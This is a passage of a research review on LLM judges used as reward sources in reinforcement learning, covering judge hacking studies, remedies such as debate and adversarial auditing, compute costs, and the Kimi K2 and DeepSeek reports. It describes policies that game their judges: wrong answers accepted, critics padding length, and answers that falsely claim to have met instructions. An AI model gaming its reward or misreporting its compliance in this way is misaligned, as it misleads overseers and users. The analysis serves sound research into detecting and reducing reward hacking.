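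Raychev and colleagues applied the same design to creative writing and got the contrary result, with verdict-only judges usually training the better policies. Their gold standard was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which got more votes. It was right on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. Across eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with verdict-only judges peaked 126 Elo points higher on average, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. In five of the eight, the lead was larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. After their peak, these policies lost 60 points on average, against 130 for the others. One version of a reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard on 79.2 per cent of stored pairs but trained a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3 per cent.

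The two studies disagree about reasoning, but in both, the judges that most resembled the gold standard did best. In one, the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, reasons before scoring, and the best judges had copied its reasoning. In the other, by Raychev and colleagues, the gold standard gives a verdict without reasoning, and so did the best judges. Raychev and colleagues say that a shared bias may explain part of their result. They asked a different judge, Qwen3-235B, to compare 80 pairs of stories from the policies at their peaks. It preferred the policy trained with the verdict-only judge 42 times, close to an even split. They also found that 94 per cent of the stories from one highly rated policy had the same opening line, a loss of variety that its rating didn't reflect.

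### Exact answers as the gold standard

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using rewards from judge models. It kept the known answers out of training and used them to measure the results, because persuasive wording can't make a wrong answer match them. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion. Each judge saw the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was correct. The judges had no special training and didn't reason before answering.

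The table shows what happened to the larger policy over 150 steps, on problems that it hadn't trained on.

| Source of the reward | Answers that the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Known answers | – | 61% → 65% |

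None of the 12 pairings of policy and judge raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any checkpoint. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on a bigger test of 500 problems when the known answers were used as the reward, so its lack of progress with the judges was due to the judges. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even with the known answers, so its results are weaker evidence about the judges.

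Most of the accepted mistakes were ordinary. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

Wang measures how deeply a judge was fooled by

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

where F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts late in training and F₀ is the share at the start. When Qwen2.5-7B judged the smaller policy, F rose from 0.16 to 0.47, so h was 0.37. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less. Size alone was a poor guide across families, however. For judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, h was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

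In this experiment, a judge's initial accuracy did help to predict how badly it would be fooled. The better a judge separated right from wrong solutions before training, the lower h tended to be, with a rank correlation of -0.69 over the 12 pairings. The 95 per cent interval is -0.94 to -0.14, so the relationship could be strong or weak. Wang, unlike the study with gpt-oss-120b, tested the judges on answers from the policies they were about to train. That may be a better test for a trainer to run than agreement on other models' answers.

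### Restraining the policy or stopping early

The evidence conflicts on whether keeping the policy close to its starting point is an effective remedy. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't help, and note that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found no measurable benefit either. When Raychev and colleagues varied the corresponding setting in their training method, the weakest restraint they tried gave the highest gold rating, peaking at 1122, compared with 357 for the strongest.

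*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports the opposite on GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer. Without a penalty, the judge's scores climbed while true accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, and a penalty on the size of the training gradient did so with a better final result. A KL penalty can help only if exploiting the judge moves the policy further from its starting point than real improvement does. A mostly correct solution with one wrong sum is very close to what the policy already produces, so the penalty may not stop the policy from exploiting a judge that accepts such solutions.

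Stopping early would work well if trainers knew where the peak was. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that trainers can't find the peak without the correct answers, and anyone who had those wouldn't need a judge. A stopping point also doesn't carry over from one policy to another. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and their 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, while smaller ones were still near their best at about step 460. The formula of Aouad and colleagues suggests a limit based on the amount of preference data, but a generative judge also draws on what it learned before any preference training.

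### Giving the judge more help

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate by training a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. As the solver, the policy wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge then voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

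Without the critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the known answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the known answers. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for solutions. Slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, but it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

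Debate gives the policy a second way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes.

Another option is to have the judge solve the problem before it sees the policy's answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a policy built on Gemma-3-12B was trained on GSM8K with itself as the judge. In one run, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 65 to 81 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 24.2 to 23.4 per cent. Acceptance rose in three of the five runs, and true accuracy barely changed in any. A judge that first solved each problem itself accepted only about 0.5 per cent of wrong answers, before and after training, but the policies trained with it didn't clearly improve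 either. The method is also hard to apply where good answers can differ widely.

### Changing the judge

A judge that learns alongside the policy can, in principle, correct its weaknesses as the policy finds them. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one model for both roles. The model writes eight answers to each open-ended prompt, then scores them together in a single prompt. The training batches also contain answers with known rankings and problems with exact solutions, which are meant to keep its scoring accurate. The model scored 16.5 on competition mathematics and 85.2 on RewardBench, compared with 12.1 for the policy and 83.6 for the judge in a pipeline with a separate, frozen generative judge. These tests show that the policy and the judge can improve together, but not whether the policy exploited its own judgement on open-ended prompts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the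 Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other can settle on shared errors unless outside preferences correct them.

Adversarial training trains the judge on examples designed to fool it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested this on reward models and found that the resulting policies stayed closer to their starting point and were rated higher by a language model judge. The most heavily trained reward model had a higher error on ordinary test data than the original but produced better policies, so static accuracy again ranked the reward models in the wrong order. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model frozen and train one model to exploit it and another, the auditor, to recognise such exploits from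 the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained in one domain also helped to suppress exploits in others. Both studies are about reward models in general, so their results may not apply to judges that reason in text.

Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest combining several judges, but they didn't test this. An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. The eight votes in the debate experiment all came from one model, and the version without a critic still led to reward hacking. Wang used Llama-3.2-3B to judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge more than wrong answers from before training did. Answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled it somewhat more than that baseline, with h between 0.07 and 0.36. A judge from another family might therefore catch many exploits, but the Llama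 policy fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which shows that some exploits will get past several strong judges.

Human spot checks have had the least formal testing, but they exposed the most important failure in these experiments. The gold standard's scores did not reveal the problem with the Llama policy, but people could find it by reading about 100 of its answers. Spot checks work best when the exploit is obvious to a reader, and are less reliable for errors like the wrong total in the pictures problem, which someone skimming the solution could easily miss.

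## Measurements of cost and latency

Longer reasoning, repeated votes and debate all require more text from the judge, and during training the judge must produce it at every step. The size of this overhead depends on whether one measures total compute, throughput or latency. Total compute is the number of operations the hardware performs. Throughput is the number of judgements all the machines together finish per second. Latency is the time between sending an answer to the judge and getting its reward back. Doubling the number of machines can double the throughput, but the total compute stays the same and a single judgement takes about as long as before.

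### Why writing takes longer than reading

Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, analyse reinforcement learning with two quantities from the theory of parallel computing. Work, W, is the total number of operations. Depth, D, is the longest chain of operations that have to happen one after another. If p processors share the work, the running time T lies within the limits

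$$\max\left(\frac{W}{p},\, D\right) \le T \le \frac{W}{p} + D$$

with time in units of one operation. More processors reduce the first term but can't reduce the depth.

A scalar reward model needs few sequential steps, because the whole answer already exists and the network can process all of its tokens in parallel. A generative judge has to write its tokens one at a time, since each depends on those before it. In the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues, the judge with the longest reasoning wrote an average of 982 tokens, which takes almost a thousand sequential passes.

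The difference in total compute is much smaller. A token requires roughly the same number of operations whether it is input or output. If the instructions, prompt and answer come to 1,500 tokens, a scalar model processes 1,500 tokens and a judge of the same size processes 2,482, including its own output, or 65 per cent more. The gap in machine time is wider because the hardware must load the model's weights from memory for every pass, and a pass that produces a single token uses little of the hardware's computing capacity. Servers recover much of this loss by processing many judgements at once, so that each time the weights are loaded, every judgement advances by one token.

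Besta and colleagues note that the policy's token-by-token generation already takes up most of the training time, while a scalar reward model takes little time by comparison. A reasoning judge also generates its output token by token, which adds a second slow stage.

### The time for one training step

If the stages run one after another, a step takes

$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{generate}} + T_{\text{judge}} + T_{\text{update}}$$

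GRPO can't calculate any advantage in a group until every rollout in it has a reward, and the update usually starts only when the whole batch is ready. The judging time therefore depends on the slowest judgement. At 100 tokens a second, a judgement of average length takes about 10 seconds, but one that reaches the 4,096-token limit set by Liu, Yu and colleagues takes 41 seconds.

Even rare, very long judgements can cause delays. If only one in 200 reached the length limit, 99 per cent of steps with a batch of 1,024 would still include at least one. Reinforcement learning mainly taught the judges to finish properly, which probably shortened the policy's training steps as well.

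Part of the waiting disappears if the judge starts on each rollout as soon as it is complete, while the policy is still writing the others. Besta and colleagues call this stage fusion. Asynchronous execution goes further: the policy writes the next batch while the judge scores the previous one. If all three stages overlap completely on separate machines, the slowest one sets the pace:

$$T_{\text{step}} \approx \max(T_{\text{generate}},\, T_{\text{judge}},\, T_{\text{update}})$$

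Suppose generation takes 60 seconds, judging 40 and the update 30. A step takes 130 seconds if these run in sequence and 60 if they overlap completely. If the policy generates and updates on the same machines, as it did for Liu, Yu and colleagues, the step takes at least 90 seconds. In both overlapped cases, judging adds no time to the step, although it requires as much computation as before. The disadvantage of overlap is that the policy learns from answers written by a slightly older version of itself, so asynchronous systems limit how old those answers may be.

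### Judgements and tokens per step

The number of tokens the judge generates per step is the number of prompts times the judgements per prompt times the tokens per judgement. The table assumes 128 prompts, 8 rollouts per prompt and 982 tokens per judgement.

| Way of judging a group | Judgements per prompt | Tokens written per step |
|---|---|---|
| One score per rollout | 8 | 1.0 million |
| Eight votes per rollout | 64 | 8.0 million |
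| Every pair, in one order | 28 | 3.5 million |
| Every pair, in both orders | 56 | 7.0 million |
| Every rollout against 8 anchors | 64 | 8.0 million |

Even the method that uses the fewest tokens among these uses 1.2 billion over 1,200 steps. In offline evaluation, judging a finished model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval2 prompts once would take about 0.8 million tokens, less than a single training step uses, and nothing has to wait for the result.

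### Measured training times

Liu, Yu and colleagues split 64 Nvidia A100 GPUs equally between the policy and the reasoning judge. The run took about 120 hours for 1,200 steps, or about six minutes per step, and used about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge. Training the judge had taken 160 to 240 GPU-hours for imitating the gold standard and another 640 to 1,280 for reinforcement learning. Excluding the compute for the gold standard's labels, using the judge to train one policy therefore took at least two and a half times as many GPU-hours as training the judge. A larger judge can change this balance because it takes more compute to train. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM-27B in 34.8 hours on 128 A100s, which is about 4,450 GPU-hours.

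How busy the judge's GPUs were depends on whether the batch size of 1,024 refers to rollouts or prompts, which is unclear. If it refers to rollouts, each GPU generated fewer than 90 tokens a second on average. A GPU can generate far more when it works on many judgements at once, so half of the hardware would have been idle for much of the run. If it refers to prompts, there were eight times as many judgements and the GPUs were much busier.

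Training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. If the pairwise judge saw each pair of the 8 answers once, it made 28 comparisons, which is only 3.5 times the 8 scores a pointwise judge gives and can't alone explain the slowdown. If it saw each pair in both orders, it made seven times as many comparisons as there were scores. Assuming a comparison took as long as a score, judging would then have to account for about five-sixths of the pointwise run's time for the whole run to take six times as long. The judge may also have written more per comparison than per score, because it had two answers to discuss.

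The ranking study *RRC* timed six kinds of reward on a fixed amount of hardware, using groups of 8 rollouts and 8-billion-parameter judges. For the scalar model, "judgements" are single forward passes that generate no text.

| Reward | Judgements per prompt | Hours | Increase over scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8 | 8.2 | – |
| Token probability | 8 | 10.5 | 28% |
| Wins against anchors | 64 | 10.6 | 29% |
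| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 512 | 11.8 | 44% |
| Wins within the group | 28 | 13.2 | 61% |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 224 | 15.2 | 85% |

These increases are modest, given that the rewards also produced better policies than the scalar model did. But they are increases in elapsed time, which didn't rise with the number of judgements. Using anchors took 2.6 hours less than making comparisons within the group, despite requiring more than twice as many judgements.

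### Why anchors were faster

*RRC* presents anchors as a way to save comparisons, but it misstates how quickly the number of comparisons grows when every pair of rollouts is compared. For m rollouts, this takes m(m-1)/2 comparisons, which grows with the square of m. The paper labels this as order m log m, although its main text describes it as quadratic. Some sorting methods need only about m log m comparisons, but this method compares every pair. The gap between m log m and the actual number of pairs is small for groups of 8, which have 28 pairs, and large for groups of 64, which have 2,016.

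Comparing m rollouts with n anchors takes mn comparisons. This is fewer than comparing every pair only if

$$n < \frac{m-1}{2}$$

The paper describes this condition as typical in practice, but for groups of 8 it allows at most three anchors, and the experiments used eight. Anchors would save comparisons in larger groups. With 64 rollouts and 8 anchors, 512 comparisons would replace 2,016.

Something else must therefore explain the shorter time. Preparing the anchors in advance doesn't explain it, because the 10.6 hours seem to include that step, which took about an hour on 16 GPUs and was followed by about nine hours of training. Training with anchors was faster even than training with token probabilities, which needed only 8 judgements per prompt. With token probabilities, the current policy also has to write a new reference answer for each prompt. That extra work can't explain the difference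 between anchors and comparisons within the group, because those comparisons don't need reference answers either.

Overlap between judging and other work can explain why extra comparisons add little time. The researchers ran eight copies of the judge on eight GPUs and sent them requests while other work continued. A comparison with an anchor can start as soon as its rollout is finished, whereas a comparison between two rollouts has to wait for both. But this advantage is too small to make anchors faster, because when seven of the eight rollouts are finished, 8 of the 64 anchor comparisons still have to wait for the last one, compared with 7 of the 28 comparisons within the group.

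The runs may also have produced different amounts of text. A policy may learn to write longer answers under one reward than under another, which slows both generation and judging. The judge may also need less reasoning to compare a rollout with an anchor from the original model than to choose between two similar rollouts, especially once the policy has improved. Ordinary variation between runs on a shared cluster could add to the difference. Without token counts for each run, these explanations are guesses, and the timings don't show that anchors need less compute.

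The study also reports that the extra ranking computation takes about 0.5 milliseconds per batch, compared with 0.2 for the scalar model. Half a millisecond is far too short for a language model to write a critique, so this figure probably covers only counting wins and sorting results.

### Whether parallel votes add little latency

Votes can be generated independently, so generating eight in parallel can take little longer than generating one, as Liu, Wang and colleagues claim. This holds only if the machines have spare capacity.

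Suppose a GPU can generate up to 32 judgements at once, each at 100 tokens a second. Eight votes on a single answer then take about 10 seconds, the same as one vote. In a training step with 1,024 rollouts and 32 such GPUs, one vote per rollout already gives each GPU 32 judgements to generate. Eight votes per rollout give it 256, which raises the judging time from about 10 seconds to 79. Bringing the time back to 10 seconds would require eight times as many GPUs.

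In the *RRC* timings, eight votes lengthened training by 11 per cent with anchors and by 15 per cent with within-group comparisons. The claim therefore held up reasonably well for elapsed time, which suggests that the judge's GPUs had spare capacity or that most of the extra work overlapped with other steps. Short critiques may also have helped. With anchors and eight votes, one pass through the 7,500 training prompts takes 3.84 million comparisons. If the run made one pass, each of the eight judge GPUs finished about 11 comparisons per second, which would be hard with thousand-token critiques.

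Total compute grows somewhat less than eightfold, since a server can read the prompt and answer once and reuse the result for every vote. In the earlier example with 1,500 tokens of input, one judgement requires processing 2,482 tokens and eight require 9,356, nearly four times as many. DeepSeek-GRM benefits less from this when it judges several answers together, because shuffling them before each vote changes the text the model reads.

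### Overlapping and preparing the work

Asynchronous judging is the easiest remedy to combine with the others because it leaves the judge unchanged. Besta and colleagues examine which forms of parallel execution 13 training frameworks support, including OpenRLHF, HybridFlow and AReaL. They consider stage fusion underexplored in training pipelines that run several models. A judge on its own machines can work while the policy generates or updates, but those machines stand idle when there is nothing to judge. Running the judge and the policy on the same machines avoids this idle time but gives up most of the overlap. *RRC* appears to have used asynchronous requests for all its generative judges, so its timings don't show how much time the asynchronous requests saved.

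Preparing material before training saves time only if the training loop can reuse it. Preparing the anchors in *RRC* took about 16 GPU-hours, and later runs on the same prompts could reuse them. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest preparing principles in the same way. If the principles made up 300 of a judgement's 982 tokens, storing them would cut the number of tokens the judge generates by about 30 per cent. The judge would still have to process them as input, but it can process input tokens much faster than it generates output tokens.

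Since the answers don't exist before online training begins, the stored principles would have to come from the prompt alone. Hu and colleagues obtained better policies with one shared list of criteria, which suggests that this could even improve the reward. But a single stored list would remove the variety of principles that is supposed to make voting useful.

A judge can also score several answers in one call. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM on prompts with more than two answers, either showing it all the answers together or pairing the best answer with each of the others in turn. It identified the best answer for 62.3 per cent of the helpfulness items when shown the full list and 62.1 per cent when shown pairs. For harmlessness, the figures were 57.0 and 57.5 per cent. Scoring a GRPO group of eight answers in one call instead of eight would let the judge read the prompt and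 write its principles only once. It would still have to critique every answer, so the number of tokens would fall by less than a factor of eight. The test also measured only whether the judge found the best answer, whereas GRPO uses all eight scores.

### Shorter reasoning and smaller judges

The table shows the step with 1,024 rollouts at each of the three reasoning lengths that Liu, Yu and colleagues tested, again with 1,500 input tokens per judgement.

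| Average reasoning | Tokens written per step | Tokens read and written per step |
|---|---|---|
| 982 tokens | 1.0 million | 2.5 million |
| 200 tokens | 0.2 million | 1.7 million |
| 43 tokens | 0.04 million | 1.6 million |

Shortening the judge's reasoning from 982 tokens to 200 cuts its output by 80 per cent but total compute by only about 31 per cent, because the judge still has to process the same input. The shorter reasoning also led to worse policies, as measured by the gold standard.

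A judge that uses long reasoning only where it helps could avoid some of this loss. Reinforcement learning moved DeepSeek-GRM in that direction. On RewardBench, its judgements became much longer for reasoning tasks, stayed about the same length for chat and became slightly shorter for safety. Accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 79.2 to 83.8 per cent.

Another option is to train the judge to write out its reasoning, then leave the reasoning out when the judge supplies rewards. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Reward Models*, a study of rewards for robots. They trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to look at an image of the robot at work, explain what it shows and estimate how much of the task is complete. During the robot's training, the model returned only the estimate. This reward was the most successful of their three learned rewards in simulation, and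 one of the others came from a model that wrote a short comparison first. The models also differed in other ways, including which parts of the network the researchers trained, so the result shows that the approach can work but not how leaving out the explanation affected performance.

Halving a judge's parameters roughly halves the operations per token and leaves more memory for simultaneous judgements. Liu, Yu and colleagues limited their reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters because of the expense, and the gold standard's scores also kept rising with the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge. If the smaller judge could run on half of the judge's GPUs without slowing the policy's training, it would save 1,920 GPU-hours per run. Training a judge takes 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours, so with the first policy, distillation could already save more compute than it uses.

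### Asking the judge less often

Robot training can use a reward after every movement, much more often than chatbot training needs one, and a vision-language model is too slow to supply rewards at that rate. Wu and colleagues therefore query their reward model only every K steps and repeat its last reward in between. With K = 10, a 200-step episode needs 20 queries instead of 200. All three of their rewards raised the robot's average success rate in simulation above that of a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations, so a policy can learn from rewards supplied this way. But repeating rewards also prolongs errors. If the model overestimates the robot's progress once, the policy receives the inflated reward for all K steps, and if the robot drops an object just after a query, the reward doesn't reflect it until the next query.

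A chat answer usually gets only one reward, at the end, so there is no reward to hold between evaluations. The method is more relevant to training that rewards intermediate reasoning steps. Besta and colleagues point out that such training can call the reward model many times for one answer, which takes much more computation than checking only the result.

For ordinary answers, a trainer could score everything with a scalar model and use the reasoning judge only where the scalar model is uncertain. A Bradley-Terry model is uncertain when two answers have nearly equal scores, because its predicted preference is then close to 50 per cent. GRPO also magnifies small errors in these cases. If one prompt in five went to the judge, the judge would write 0.2 million tokens per step instead of 1.0 million. The trainer would have to send the judge every answer in a group, because GRPO compares scores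 within a group directly and the two models score on different scales.

This approach misses cases where the reward model is confident but wrong. A discriminative verifier gave the wrong solution about streaming services a nearly perfect score, so a rule based on uncertainty would never have sent it to the judge that found the mistake. Reward hacking makes such cases more common. Sending the judge a random sample of the confident cases as well would catch some of these errors with little extra compute.

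## What developers report about judges in their training runs

Developers have used generative judges in large training runs despite their low efficiency. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 partly on the model's own judgements, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). The model appeared in July 2025, three months after Liu, Wang and colleagues described low efficiency as an obstacle to large-scale use. DeepSeek used a generative reward model for part of the training described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company reports that it has replaced scalar reward models with a generative one.

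DeepSeek used generative judges before DeepSeek-GRM. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using DeepSeek-V3 itself, with voting, to give feedback on open-ended questions. The company based this choice on RewardBench, where the model scored 87.0 with one judgement and 89.6 with six votes. Voting raised the score most on reasoning items, from 84.3 to 89.2, and made no difference on ordinary chat. The benchmark therefore gave only modest support for voting on open-ended questions, and a judge's accuracy only weakly predicts its value in training.

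The table summarises how the three later models used judges.

| Model and tasks | Judge | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, creative writing and open-ended questions | K2 itself | Pairs of answers, compared using several rubrics |
| Kimi K2, instructions that code can't check | A language model | Whether the answer follows the instruction |
| Kimi K2, faithfulness to the context | A separate trained model | Whether each factual claim has support |
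| DeepSeek-V3.2, general tasks and some search tasks | A generative reward model | A rubric for each prompt |
| DeepSeek-V4, tasks that are hard to verify | The policy itself | The policy's output, with rubric-guided training data |

### Which tasks get a judge

Both companies use exact checks where they can. In DeepSeek-V3.2's main reinforcement learning stage, a rule checked the outcome of reasoning and agent tasks, with further reward terms for length and consistent language. The generative reward model scored only the general tasks. For Kimi K2, unit tests checked code, and mathematics and logic problems had known answers to check against. The Kimi K2 announcement gives writing a research report as a typical task without such a check.

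DeepSeek also designed new tasks whose answers a program could check. One prompt asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that doesn't repeat any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and other limits apply to ratings and tickets. A plan that meets every condition is hard to find but easy to check. An automated agent wrote the tasks and their checking programs, and DeepSeek kept 4,417 of the tasks. The programs check only the stated conditions, not whether anyone would enjoy the trip, so they replace a judge for only part of a plan's quality.

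DeepSeek used both kinds of reward for search tasks. Some tasks were questions with a verified answer, and others were requests from its existing helpfulness data for which searching measurably helped. The generative reward model scored the responses using detailed rubrics. DeepSeek aimed to train for both factual reliability and practical usefulness.

Moonshot divided instruction following in a similar way. Code checked requirements such as length, and a language model judged those that needed interpretation. Moonshot also checked for answers that included false claims of having followed an instruction. For example, a policy might end an explanation full of jargon with "I have kept this free of jargon", and a judge might wrongly accept the claim. In its report, Moonshot doesn't say how often this kind of reward hacking occurred or how many cases the check caught.

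Developers also use judges to select training data. Moonshot had a language model grade simulated tool-use sessions against a rubric, and kept only the successful sessions as examples for K2 to imitate. This carries less risk of reward hacking than using the judge as a reward, because the model that writes the sessions doesn't learn from the verdicts. A report that mentions a judge in data preparation is therefore not evidence for the first of the three proposed uses.

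### What the judge sees

A judge can assess only the final answer or also the steps that led to it. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research model that can think, call a search tool, cite sources and write an answer, but the rubric score depends only on the question and the final response. The rubrics evolve during training. *DR Tulu* argues that concrete rubric items make a judge less susceptible to bias and its scores more consistent. That may be true, but in the controlled experiment with gpt-oss-120b, a judge with rubrics still led to reward hacking.

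DeepSeek says that its V4 judge evaluates "policy trajectories". An agent's trajectory normally includes its actions as well as its answer, but the description doesn't specify whether the judge also reads the policy's chain of thought. This matters because a policy rewarded for its reasoning can learn to write whatever reasoning the judge scores highly. People would then have less reason to trust the chain of thought as an explanation of why the model did something. Hiding the reasoning from the judge removes this direct incentive, but the judge can then fail to detect that a correct answer was reached by a bad method.

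### How the verdicts enter training

DeepSeek-V3.2 trained with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

As a result, the spread of the judge's scores affects the size of the advantages. Scores of 1, 5, 5 and 9 give advantages four times as large as those from scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, whereas the standard formula gives both groups the same advantages.

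The change makes small errors less harmful. Suppose four answers are equally good, and the judge gives one of them 0.8 and the others 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The favoured answer gets an advantage of 0.075, whereas the standard formula would give it 1.73. Under the changed formula, a correct answer gets 0.5 when a rule accepts half the answers in its group. However, the judge's scale now needs calibration. DeepSeek trained on judged and rule-checked tasks in the same stage, so general tasks would have had less influence on the policy if the judge rarely used the ends of its scale.

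Kimi K2 also subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, but it uses a different training objective. For each of K answers to a prompt, the loss includes the term

$$\left(r_i - \bar{r} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^2$$

where π_old is the policy that wrote the answers, π_θ is the policy being trained, and τ controls how strongly training holds the policy back. The term is zero when

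$$\pi_\theta(y_i) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)\, e^{(r_i - \bar{r})/\tau}$$

If τ is 0.5, an answer with a reward 0.25 above the mean should become about 1.65 times as likely. If the judge's scores were twice as far apart, the factor would be 2.72. K2's judge ranks answers through pairwise comparisons, but the report doesn't explain how that ranking becomes the numerical reward r. The training comparisons in *RRC* and by Yang and colleagues suggest that this conversion could matter a great deal.

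In DeepSeek-V4, judged rewards reach the finished model indirectly. The company first trained specialist models for different domains with fine-tuning and GRPO. It then merged more than ten of them into one model through on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-V3.2. The merged model writes its own text and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token, weighted by each specialist's importance:

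$$L = \sum_i w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

Here π_θ is the merged model and π_Ei is specialist i. This objective contains no reward, so the final merging needs no judge. But it also means the merged model could inherit a specialist's exploits. If a writing specialist had learned to get higher scores from its judge with a certain kind of opening, distillation would teach the merged model to write the same openings.

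### Rules against reward hacking and their side effects

Moonshot's report gives the most detail about what a judge rewards. Its core rubrics ask for clear and relevant answers, natural conversation and an objective tone without flattery. Further rubrics, written by its data team, cover particular kinds of request. Two stricter rules specifically target reward hacking:

- An answer must not begin by praising the user or the question.
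- An answer must not explain why it is good or how well it has met the request.

The second rule addresses text aimed at the judge rather than the user. It would catch a sentence such as "This response covers every aspect of your question", but a policy could still influence the judge through formatting, length or a confident tone. Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but K2 can still weigh the rubrics against its own prior preferences, so the rubrics don't fully specify what training rewards.

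The rules discourage disclaimers and hedging, and the core rubrics favour a single clear choice when a user asks for a recommendation. If a user asks which of two jobs to accept without mentioning salary, location or career plans, an answer that says the choice depends on these facts may lose to one that confidently recommends the first job. Moonshot warns that K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result, and suggests that later rubrics could treat uncertainty more carefully. It reports no measurement of this effect.

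Here the judge could apply its rubric perfectly and still train the model to be overconfident. More accurate judging or more votes wouldn't help, because the fault would lie in the criteria. In the controlled experiments, by contrast, policies exploited the judge's mistakes.

### What the finished models' results can show

Kimi K2 did especially well on creative writing, which its self-judging covered. It scored 85.0 on the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 72.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six other models tested. On the hard prompts, K2 scored 54.5, behind Claude Opus 4 at 59.7. However, a language model judges this benchmark, and the Llama policy that had learned to exploit judges scored even higher on creative writing.

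On July 17, 2025, K2 ranked fifth on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard and first among open models, based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model whose answers scored well only with other models would be unlikely to rank so high. But the votes don't separate the effect of the judge from that of pre-training, supervised examples or verifiable rewards. They also might not show overconfidence, since users can't always tell when an answer should have been more cautious.

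The faithfulness results have a similar weakness. Moonshot modelled its faithfulness judge on the framework of FACTS Grounding, which may have favoured K2 on that benchmark. K2 scored 88.5, the highest of the models with a reported result. It also did well on two tests with different judges, scoring 98.9 on HHEM and 92.6 on FaithJudge, so adapting to one judge probably doesn't explain the whole result. It is unclear how much the faithfulness reward contributed, because there is no comparison with a version of K2 trained without it.

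DeepSeek claims that V4's judge gives "highly robust scoring" and achieves superior performance with little human annotation, but DeepSeek gives no measurements alongside these claims. Comparing V4 with V3.2 wouldn't isolate the judge's effect, because DeepSeek also changed the architecture, the pre-training data and the final training stage.

These reports are better evidence that generative judges are practical at scale than that they are the best source of rewards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and DeepSeek-V3.2's final training lasted thousands of steps. Both figures exceed those in the gpt-oss-120b experiment. A company probably wouldn't keep a costly component through several generations of models if it seemed useless in internal tests. But developers choose what to publish, and one that tried a generative judge and abandoned it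 might never report the failure. Accounts from two companies also can't establish how common the practice is.

### Letting the policy judge itself

In DeepSeek-V4, the same network writes answers and judges them, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. Moonshot describes K2 as its own critic, though its references to updating "the critic model" leave open whether the two roles always share the same weights. K2's self-judging works as follows:

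1. During supervised training, K2 learns to judge from a mixture of public and internal preference data.
2. K2 writes several answers to an open-ended prompt.
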